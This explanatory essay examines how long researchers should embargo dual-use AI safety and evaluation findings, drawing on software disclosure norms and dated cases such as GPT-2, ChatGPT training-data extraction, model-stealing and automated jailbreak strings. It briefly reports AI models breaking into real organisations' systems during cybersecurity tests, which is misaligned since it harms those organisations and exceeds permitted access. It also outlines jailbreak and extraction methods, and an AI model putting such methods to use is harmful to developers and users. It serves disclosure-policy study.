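# How long to delay publication of dual-use AI evaluation and safety results

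## What is delayed, and what the delay is meant to buy

Researchers who study AI systems sometimes produce dual-use results, which are findings that would help an attacker as much as a defender. For example, a model may find an unknown flaw in widely used software, or a tester may find a way to make a chatbot give help that it normally refuses. Delaying publication gives the people who can reduce the danger time to work, but it also keeps everyone else uninformed and doesn't stop an attacker who finds the same thing independently.

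Software security has long handled this choice through coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling those who can fix a problem before telling the public. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between people who find flaws and the vendors who must fix them. In the process it describes, the finder keeps asking what to do with the knowledge and who else needs it, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to inform.

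Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether AI researchers should "abstain from or merely delay publishing of some findings" for security reasons. They pointed to computer security as a precedent and warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy.

### Five kinds of result

Delaying publication helps only if someone can use the time to make people safer. For several kinds of AI research results, it is far from certain that anyone can.

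The easiest case is a flaw that a model finds in other people's software. The defenders are the maintainers, who write a fix, and the users, who are protected once they are running the fixed version. Both steps can be slow. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 findings reported to 680 projects by November 2, 2026, and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched, or about one in eight. The total includes reports only days old and some that no outside reviewer had checked. Anthropic adds that a released patch may not be widely installed. The time between release and installation is called the patch gap.

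Some results reveal a way past a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help, such as refusal training or a filter on its output. The defender is then the company that runs the model. If the company serves the model from its own computers, it can update the safeguards for every user at once, and "protected" means that the update works. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, and the developer cannot recall or update the copies. A delay of any length then does nothing to repair the model itself.

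Capability measurements include scores on hacking tests and estimates of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a tool than with what they had before. These results can't be patched the way a software flaw can. The defenders are a loose group of government agencies, network operators and other AI developers, and they can be "protected" only in the sense of being better prepared. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) showed that AI agents could drive self-spreading malicious software that adapts as it spreads. The researchers had no single vendor to notify. They briefed several Canadian government bodies before publication, and those conversations shaped their containment, their pre-publication review and their plans for controlling access. Such preparation is useful but has no obvious end date.

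Evaluation materials may also be held back. These are the tasks, prompts and protocols that make up a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can help with serious harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Here the defenders are the evaluators and developers who rely on the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding exact prompts and reusable templates. Publishing them may make misuse easier, and it spoils the benchmark because it is then hard to show that a model did not train on the questions. Delay can't buy time to fix the second problem, because there is no fix. Secrecy protects a test for as long as people use it, so the natural time to release the materials is when the test is retired.

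The hardest case may be a safety method that attackers can also use. Research on how to screen for illegal sexual imagery, for instance, also teaches people how to evade the screen. A delay would be meant to give the platforms and agencies that do the screening time to adopt a screen that withstands this evasion, but such a screen may not exist. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, finds two obstacles to borrowing coordinated disclosure from software security. Generative AI misuse has no coordinating body comparable to CERT/CC, and coordinated disclosure depends on the people who are privately warned having both the incentive and the ability to repair the harm.

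### What counts as an embargo

An embargo is a period in which people who know a result deliberately do not publish it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide release decisions into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). An embargo is a choice about timing, and much of the confusion in this area comes from using the word for choices about content and distribution too.

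An embargo differs from permanent secrecy because it must end. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* says that an embargo must name the exact date and time at which it ends, should last from a few days to a few months, and must not become indefinite through repeated extensions. An embargo is an informal agreement that any party may leave, unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract with penalties. CERT/CC also warns that an embargo is more likely to fail the longer it lasts and the more people it includes. When it ends, the parties may publish but do not have to.

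Outsiders normally cannot tell an embargo from secrecy, because they see nothing in either case. To make the difference visible, Anthropic keeps a public ledger that lists a date and a hash for each finding. The hash is a string of characters computed from the details that does not reveal them. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the finding's status and severity, and it names the project only when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then check the published details against the original hash. The ledger held 7,349 entries in early November 2026.

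*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured how people can plant material online so that AI search engines cite it. It published the measurements but withheld the working templates, and it set no date for releasing them, so this is redaction rather than an embargo. The paper argued that a commercial market for such manipulation already existed, that the measurements would, by the researchers' own estimate, help defenders more than manipulators, and that nobody could judge how bad the problem was without them.

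Delaying the release of a model withholds a working tool rather than knowledge. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected technology and security companies, and refused to release it publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic did not delay publishing its evaluation of the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came out on the day of the announcement and described how good the model was at finding and exploiting flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute also published its own test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

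A paper that takes eight months to write and get through review is not under embargo either, because its authors are not waiting for anybody to act. Those months protect no one unless the authors have warned a defender in the meantime.

### Three clocks

An embargo can end on a date, on a condition, or when a reviewer decides that it should.

The simplest way to end a delay is to set a date in advance. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre publishes 45 days after the initial report whether or not a patch exists, though it may publish earlier or later in unusual cases such as active exploitation. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, also works to a deadline. A vendor cannot prolong the delay by being slow, but the date may arrive before a defence is ready.

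A condition ends the delay when a particular event happens, usually the arrival of a defence. When outsiders report a flaw in OpenAI's software, the company keeps the report confidential until it has a solution or a sufficient mitigation, and only then works out a disclosure timeline with the finder. This suits a problem of unknown difficulty, but if the defence never comes, the delay need never end. For flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits to no strict timeline. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if, for example, attackers are already exploiting the flaw or the vendor does not respond. CERT/CC would not call such an arrangement an embargo, because it sets no end date.

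The remaining option is to let someone judge when the delay should end, and it then matters a lot who that is. Under one version of its bug bounty rules, Anthropic asks finders to say nothing about a flaw until they have its written confirmation, so the company with the faulty product decides when the public hears. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside evaluators who work inside an AI company, describes a contract clause that would let the company block publication of the findings, as long as the purpose and dates of the engagement stayed public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more independent judge, a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and an outside expert. The committee would have to set a date or condition for reviewing the restriction, and its members would sign a public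 log entry. Anyone could contest a restriction that stayed in place past its date, and a committee with at least half new members would then review the case.

Many policies base the delay on both a fixed period and the release of a patch. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a default deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes sooner. Full technical details generally follow about 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. Reports sent before 2027 stay under the older 90-day deadline. For biological-risk evaluations, the March 2025 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests keeping a specific model vulnerability private until the developer has patched it,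 or for a preset time such as 12 months.

### The two windows

CERT/CC's *Principles of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the aim as a balance between letting defenders act and not increasing the attackers' advantage. Three periods make this balance concrete. The protection time runs from the day defenders hear of a result to the day the exposed systems or people are protected. The defender's window also starts when defenders hear of the result, but it ends when attackers can use it. The attacker's window is the time when attackers can use the result and some targets are still unprotected. It equals the protection time minus the defender's window, or zero if protection comes first.

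Suppose a maintainer learns of a flaw on day 0 and releases a fix on day 30, and the last exposed users install it on day 75. Attackers work out the flaw from the fix and have a working attack on day 40. The defender's window is 40 days and the attacker's window is 75 − 40 = 35 days. Now suppose the attackers find the flaw on their own on day 10, which is called rediscovery. The maintainer still releases the fix on day 30, but the defender's window shrinks to 10 days and the attacker's window grows to 65.

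| Attackers can use the flaw on | Defender's window | Attacker's window |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 (they find it themselves) | 10 days | 65 days |
| Day 30 (they work from the fix within hours) | 30 days | 45 days |
| Day 40 (they work from the fix in ten days) | 40 days | 35 days |
| Day 80 (after everyone has installed the fix) | 80 days | 0 days |

The day-30 row is plausible. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) described tests in which the model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches. In tests on kernel flaws, the slowest of its eight exploits took about 5.7 hours.

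An embargo blocks only one of the attackers' routes, reading the publication. If the finder in this example had promised silence until day 90, the first three rows would be the same. In the day-10 case, silence could even do harm, because users would not know they had a reason to switch off the vulnerable feature. Disclosure policies therefore make exceptions for flaws under attack. Anthropic, for example, cuts its target to 7 days once it learns of active exploitation.

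The arithmetic also overstates exposure by treating all users as exposed until day 75, when many will have installed the fix weeks earlier. It understates the harm to a hospital by counting a day of its exposure the same as a day for a hobbyist's server. A formula for the best delay therefore needs more than these two numbers. It also needs a date when exposure ends, and there is no such date for a capability score or an evasion technique that no screen can catch. For results like those, a longer embargo can postpone the attackers' start without bringing the end of exposure any nearer.

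### Four positions

People who have to set the length of a delay take four different positions. Some would publish at once, because attackers may already know about the finding and defenders cannot act on it until they are told. Others favour a fixed deadline, which gives defenders time to work without letting them stall publication. A third group would wait until a defence works, however long that takes, because publishing earlier helps attackers harm people who cannot yet protect themselves. A fourth group favours tiered disclosure, in which the finding is published promptly but only approved recipients get the details that would help an attacker.

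## How long AI results have been held back so far

Measuring a delay requires the dates when researchers found a result, told someone who could act on it, and published it. AI papers often omit at least one of these. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes recovering a person's name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its ethics statement says the researchers disclosed their findings to OpenAI but doesn't say when, so a reader can't tell how long OpenAI had to respond before publication.

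The date of the warning matters most, because it shows whether a result was deliberately held back or simply took time to prepare. A randomized trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Six months is an ordinary time for analysing a trial and writing it up, so the gap alone doesn't show that the results were embargoed.

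### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It published a paper on the model and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full version with 1.5 billion. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model on November 5. The delay lasted 264 days, based on the dates in Wikipedia's *GPT-2*.

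OpenAI at first withheld the full model without giving a release schedule, and began describing a "staged release" only in May, MIT Technology Review reported. Some researchers thought the caution sensible, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between versions gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Outside researchers also used the time. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

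Neither finding was a reason to release the full model, and OpenAI still lacked the defence it had hoped for, a reliable detector of machine-written text. In August it had estimated that such a detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time in real use. By November its own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. It published the model anyway because it judged that the added harm would be small. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and readers found the full model only slightly more credible than the previous version (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). OpenAI also wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

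It's hard to say whether OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model prevented any misuse. The absence of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger models, so for the last part of the delay a capable attacker could have got a similar model elsewhere. The delay might have stopped being effective even sooner if Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI had not adopted similar staged releases for their own models.

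*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that staged releases still had no standard time frame, and estimated that substantial research on social effects could take anywhere from several weeks to years. It also records that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Attacks on commercial models

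When an attack targets a hosted model, researchers can warn the company that runs it, and the delay before publication is better recorded. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way to make ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and output text it had memorised in training. They recovered more than ten thousand memorised passages for about $200. They discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and gave it 90 days before publishing on November 28.

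The paper appeared 140 days after the discovery, but the embargo covered only the last 90. OpenAI did not know about the problem for the first 50 days. During that time, in early August, several other researchers independently found the same trick and at least one posted about it publicly, though they didn't realise that the strange output was training data. The method was therefore already partly public when the embargo began, and Nasr and colleagues were mainly withholding an explanation of why it mattered.

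The researchers called 90 days the standard disclosure timeline and judged that publishing was now safe. In their disclosure statement, they did not describe any changes OpenAI had made, but they did explain why one company's response could be enough. As far as they knew, the attack worked on one ChatGPT model and on no other commercial model they had tested.

A few months later, many of the same researchers held back a second result for about as long. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider could recover the final layer of some commercial models by sending many queries. For two older OpenAI models, this cost less than $20. OpenAI had given permission for the test, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

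The date of discovery is debatable for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). According to the accompanying post, the researchers had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023. They built a working attack in November and sent out warnings in December, including to popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant might work there. Google changed its service after a standard 90-day period, OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the paper came out the same month.

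Both companies made a modest fix, limiting users' ability to combine two options in one query. This made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. Companies that had never offered one of those options were already safe. The dates don't show when either company began work on the fix, or how many paying customers relied on the options, so we can only guess whether such a simple change took three months just because the companies had three months.

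The researchers also worked out the sizes of two GPT-3.5 models, and OpenAI confirmed the figures, but the disclosure agreement kept them out of the paper. The embargo on the method ended after about three months, while the redaction of the sizes had no announced end.

Companies got far less notice of an attack that used automatically generated strings of text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for such strings on open-weight models. A user could add one to a harmful request to get past the safeguards, and many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots not used in the search. The paper mentions warning the companies before publication but gives no date. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* on July 27, the day the paper appeared, that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI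 "earlier in the week".

The researchers defended publication by arguing that the method was easy to implement, resembled earlier published work, and would occur to any dedicated team. They expected the added harm to be small for the time being because people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks. They still withheld some of the strings they had found.

A few days was probably enough for the companies to block the particular strings in the paper, but nobody knew how to fix the underlying weakness that their models shared. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that there was "no obvious solution" and that anyone could make as many new strings as they liked. Ninety days would have given the companies longer to build filters, but Kolter's account gives little reason to expect that they would have removed the weakness by then. In the ChatGPT case, by contrast, only one model was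 affected and the company responsible could fix it.

It is unclear which of these cases is typical. Nobody appears to have counted how many papers on safeguard attacks include the date the developer was warned, and examples from 2025 and 2026 with a full set of dates are hard to find. Saying that researchers "disclosed the results prior to publication" can mean they did so anywhere from a day to a year before.

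### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

By early 2026, AI developers were also finding flaws in other people's software, fast enough to strain the usual process for reporting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. While the team was checking and submitting the first one, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, asked for all the findings in bulk, and Anthropic sent 112 reports.

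Anthropic dates the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities to February 2026 and published its account on March 6, so the delay was at most 33 days. By then Mozilla had fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148 and planned to fix the rest in later releases, so Anthropic published the overall result before every fix was out. Publishing this quickly depended on a well-staffed maintainer that wanted the reports, and most open-source projects don't have one.

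A month later the number of flaws was far larger. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it published a 244-page model card with its evaluation. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a model card without offering the model commercially. Anthropic withheld almost all of the flaws because, it said, over 99% of them had not yet been patched. In the meantime, it published hashes for some of them, according to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026).

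*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests of how well the model turns flaws into working attacks. It came out on May 22, 45 days after the announcement. The gap looks more like the time needed to design new tests than like an embargo, since Anthropic had already announced the capability.

Anthropic provided access to the model through Project Glasswing, which it set up to give defenders what it called a head start. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixes it could disclose, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier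 model, Claude Mythos*. In April OpenAI was also preparing a similar model for release to a small set of companies, a source told Axios.

The head start depended on keeping everyone else from using Mythos, but later in April Anthropic was investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorised access through an outside vendor, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic had not detected any compromise of its own systems.

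The original rules also required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, with no announced end date. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality themselves because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers knew they were taking part. In May Anthropic changed the terms to let partners disclose that they belonged to the programme and share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, Quartz reported.

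Anthropic said it changed the terms because the programme had matured. Critics had argued that the secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. His letter arrived after Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms, so it can't have been the whole cause of the change, but the wider criticism may have contributed.

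The change affected who could hear about a flaw more than it affected when the public could. Partners still had to allow adequate time for patches, usually 90 days according to Tech Brew, and avoid releasing details that attackers could exploit. But a bank in the programme could now warn one outside it without wondering whether its contract allowed this. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) extended the partnership to about 150 more organisations. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and each new one would have made a rule against sharing harder to defend.

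### Evaluations that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, two companies disclosed that their own models had broken into real organisations during tests. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without yet knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21, eight to ten days after the attack but only about one day after it made the connection.

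The announcement led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company left them connected.

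Anthropic began the review on Thursday, July 23, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on Monday, July 27, and published on July 30. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least 91 days passed between the first break-in and the public account. For almost all of that time Anthropic did not know about the incidents, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them either. The affected organisations were exposed for as long as they would have been if Anthropic had known and kept quiet. A rule limiting embargoes would not have helped them, but earlier monitoring might have.

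Anthropic published while it was still working with two of the three victim organisations on repairs and before it had reached the third. This carried less risk because the models had mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so attackers could learn little from the report. Anthropic did not name the organisations, and it withheld most of the transcripts to protect them. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week and the rest when it could, but gave no date for these. It was also discussing a review in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, would see all the transcripts.

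### The dates side by side

Each delay in the table runs from the first warning to publication unless otherwise noted. A dash means no date or reason is known.

| Result | Found | Warning given | Published | Delay | Reason given for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model (OpenAI) | By Feb 14, 2019 | Feb 14, 2019, to the public | Nov 5, 2019 | 264 days | Time to study risks as models grew |
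| ChatGPT's training data (Nasr and colleagues) | Jul 11, 2023 | Aug 30, 2023 | Nov 28, 2023 | 90 days | Standard disclosure period |
| Automated jailbreaks (Zou and colleagues) | – | Same week as publication | Jul 27, 2023 | A few days | Others would find the method anyway |
| Part of a commercial model (Carlini and colleagues) | Oct–Nov 2023 | Dec 2023 | Mar 2024 | About 3 months | Standard disclosure period |
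| Novice biology trial | Ended Aug 2025 | – | Feb 2026 | About 6 months from the trial's end | – |
| Firefox flaws, overall result (Ben Asher and colleagues) | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | Mar 6, 2026 | At most 33 days | Most fixes were out |
| Mythos Preview's capabilities (Anthropic) | By Apr 7, 2026 | Apr 7, 2026, to the public | Apr 7, 2026 | None after the announcement | Defenders needed to act urgently |
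| Glasswing partners' findings (Quartz) | From Apr 2026 | – | Outside sharing allowed from May 2026 | Under 2 months from launch | Partners wanted confidentiality |
| OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face | Jul 20, 2026 | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Jul 21, 2026 | 1 day from OpenAI's discovery | – |
| Claude's three break-ins (Anthropic) | Jul 24, 2026 | Jul 27, 2026 | Jul 30, 2026 | 3 days | Other labs should check their own tests |

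This section covers only cases whose dates somebody recorded, so they are not a fair sample and averaging them would be meaningless. The closest thing to a customary period is the 90 days that researchers gave companies to fix a flaw in a hosted model. The evidence for it is two papers from largely the same group. Eight of the ten people who wrote the ChatGPT paper also worked on the model-extraction paper. The researchers took the 90-day figure from software security, and nothing in either paper suggests that they worked out how long an AI company needs to fix a flaw.

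Delays were shorter when a fix came quickly, as with Firefox, or when waiting seemed unlikely to help much, as with the automated jailbreaks. The only clearly deliberate delay of much more than 90 days was for GPT-2, when OpenAI withheld the model but had already published the paper about it.

Other kinds of result have no customary delay. One jailbreak paper with a few days' notice is not enough to establish a norm for attacks that work across many companies' models. Delays for capability measurements range from none, for Mythos Preview, to six months, for the biology trial, whose delay may have had nothing to do with security. None of the dated cases involves the planned release of withheld test questions or a safety method that attackers could also use, and none tests the Frontier Model Forum's suggested 12-month delay for biological-risk vulnerabilities.

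## The case for publishing at once

In most of the cases with full dates, researchers gave a company at least a few days' notice. Supporters of full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw to everyone as early as possible, think such waiting usually does more harm than good. The idea comes from software security, where Bruce Schneier is one of its best-known defenders.

Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, describes how the danger from a flaw changes over time. The danger is small while nobody knows about the flaw, grows as word spreads, and jumps when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit the flaw. It falls when the vendor releases a patch, but never to zero, because many users don't install it. Schneier calls the area under the curve of danger over time the "window of exposure", so a week of great danger can count for more than a year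 of slight danger. Both sides of the debate want to shrink that area. Advocates of secrecy try to keep the danger low by limiting who knows about the flaw, while advocates of full disclosure try to shorten the period of danger by forcing a quick fix.

### Users can only guard against what they know about

People who don't know about a flaw will choose products and set up defences as if it did not exist. Schneier gives the example of a flaw that the researcher Niels Ferguson found in HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting digital video. Ferguson withheld the details because he feared prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the break "theoretical" and said the system was secure, so a company thinking of buying it had to trust either Ferguson or Intel.

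In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone, as Sherwood News (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulls Fable and Mythos access worldwide*. The government had told Anthropic about a possible way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and could also affect other companies' models. Officials gave few specifics, so customers lost the models without being able to judge who was right.

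Secrecy can also leave defensive tools out of date. In *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001), Elias Levy, who moderated the mailing list Bugtraq, where many researchers published flaws, describes a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Its details never became public, and few makers of scanning and intrusion-detection tools updated their products to look for it, although someone had already written a worm (a self-spreading program) that exploited it.

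This argument works best when the people at risk can protect themselves. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can switch off the affected feature before a patch exists. Network operators can prepare if they learn that AI models have become better at hacking, and a platform that screens for illegal imagery can add human reviewers if it learns that people can evade the screen. But the likely victims of a biological attack gain no protection from reading how someone got past a chatbot's safeguards, and seeing the questions in a dangerous-capability evaluation makes nobody safer. Even when knowledge helps, people often need to know only that a problem exists and how serious it is.

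The benefits are also unequal. In a message to Bugtraq, Levy conceded that detailed disclosure helps people who follow security closely and, in the short term, hurts those who don't. He hoped disclosure would help the second group too in the longer term.

### Vendors ignored private reports

Full disclosure grew out of frustration with an older system. In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw quietly told the vendor. CERT, now CERT/CC, opened in 1988 and became a clearing house for these reports. It checked them, alerted vendors and published only once a fix was available. According to Schneier, this gave vendors no reason to hurry, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

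In his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier says researchers next tried announcing that a flaw existed without giving the details. Vendors called these flaws theoretical too, and did nothing until a hacker wrote a working attack. Then they quickly released a patch. He says vendors began fixing flaws routinely only when researchers published complete details. His economic explanation is that a flaw mostly hurts the vendor's customers, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem and acts when the bad publicity becomes expensive.

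Goerzen and Coleman, who study hackers, give a similar account in *Wearing Many Hats*, which traces how hackers negotiated full-disclosure practices during the 1990s and came to be trusted as security professionals. Elsewhere, Coleman and Goerzen write that hackers "shamed software vendors into patching their bugs". Schneier's essays, however, give no figures for how long vendors took to patch before and after the change, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from publication.

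Vendors may respond only to the prospect of publication, not to publication itself. Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure*, a reply to Schneier, argues that the threat of full disclosure is what makes vendors act. Schneier nearly agrees in his 2007 essay, which calls private notice followed by publication a good idea as long as full disclosure remains the threat. In 2001 he had already said he would like researchers to give vendors a few weeks' warning and then publish as promised. This history supports a credible promise to publish better than it supports publishing on the first day.

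The threat of publication works only on someone who could fix the problem but would rather not. This may be true of a company that runs a chatbot with a known way past its safeguards, but pressure doesn't give a volunteer maintainer with dozens of unread reports more time. Nor could it have produced a quick fix for the automated jailbreaks of 2023, for which Zico Kolter saw no obvious solution, or for a screening method that has no version able to withstand evasion. Publishing a high score for dangerous capability can push a developer to strengthen its safeguards, but the capability will remain. Publishing the questions from a poor test might embarrass its creators into improving it, but would also spoil the test.

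### Outsiders need evidence to check safety claims

When a developer says its model is too weak to help someone make a biological weapon, the claim usually rests on tests that the developer ran or commissioned. Outsiders can judge the claim only if they know what the tests were and how the model did. Many developers publish "model reports" for this purpose, but these often leave out basic details.

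In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for what such reports should contain. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological risks.

| Group | What developers should report |
|---|---|
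| Threat relevance | The capability and threat in question, the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions, where the grading criteria came from, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and the techniques testers used to get good performance |
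| Model performance | Average or maximum scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How people did on the test and who they were, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion about risk, what would show it to be wrong, predictions about near-term performance, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

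An invented example from McCaslin and colleagues shows why these details matter. A developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. Without the undergraduates' score and the advance commitment, a reader couldn't tell whether a score of 58% was reassuring.

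Readers also need to know whether a model was tested with its safeguards on. The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish results both with and without them. It tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal, and both models scored 70–75%. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the chemistry scores would have thought the two models equally risky.

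A late report is much less useful, because customers and governments may already have decided whether to rely on the model. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and to be open about its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). It later released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said on April 2, 2025, that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming", but Fortune found that the report had still not appeared a week later. OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research model weeks late that year. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

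The case for outside checking is much stronger for scores than for attack instructions. Developers can publish nearly everything in the table on the day a model comes out without teaching anyone to make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out most of an example question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. If other details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Scores carry some risk, since attackers can use them to decide which models are worth trying.

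A few competent testers can confirm that a jailbreak works if they have the exact prompt. Giving the same prompt to millions of people makes the result only slightly more certain, and it gives a working method to anyone who wants to misuse the model. Similarly, a platform's critics need to know what share of images got past its screen, but few of them need to know the evasion technique.

Schneier would object that detailed attacks are also evidence. Vendors dismissed vague reports, and he says that only demonstration code can confirm that a patch works. That is a good reason to give the code to testers whom the vendor didn't choose, but a weak reason to give it to everyone before the flaw is fixed.

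Publishing the complete test would let outsiders look for badly written questions, but it would also spoil the test for later models. McCaslin and colleagues' 28 criteria assess only how a test is reported, so a developer could meet them all with a poor test, though readers of its report could at least see that the test was poor.

### The people who control an embargo may gain from silence

A company has a reason to call an embarrassing finding dangerous. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers faced a six-month embargo, according to a summary of the report in *Google's DeepMind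 slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Berkowitz's blog post *Shifting Tides* says the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI.

The scientists also said that DeepMind had stopped some papers altogether. One reportedly compared its Gemini model unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4, and another revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that such papers were blocked to avoid appearing "hostile". Blocking the ChatGPT paper would have spared OpenAI embarrassment but left ChatGPT's users unaware of the vulnerabilities.

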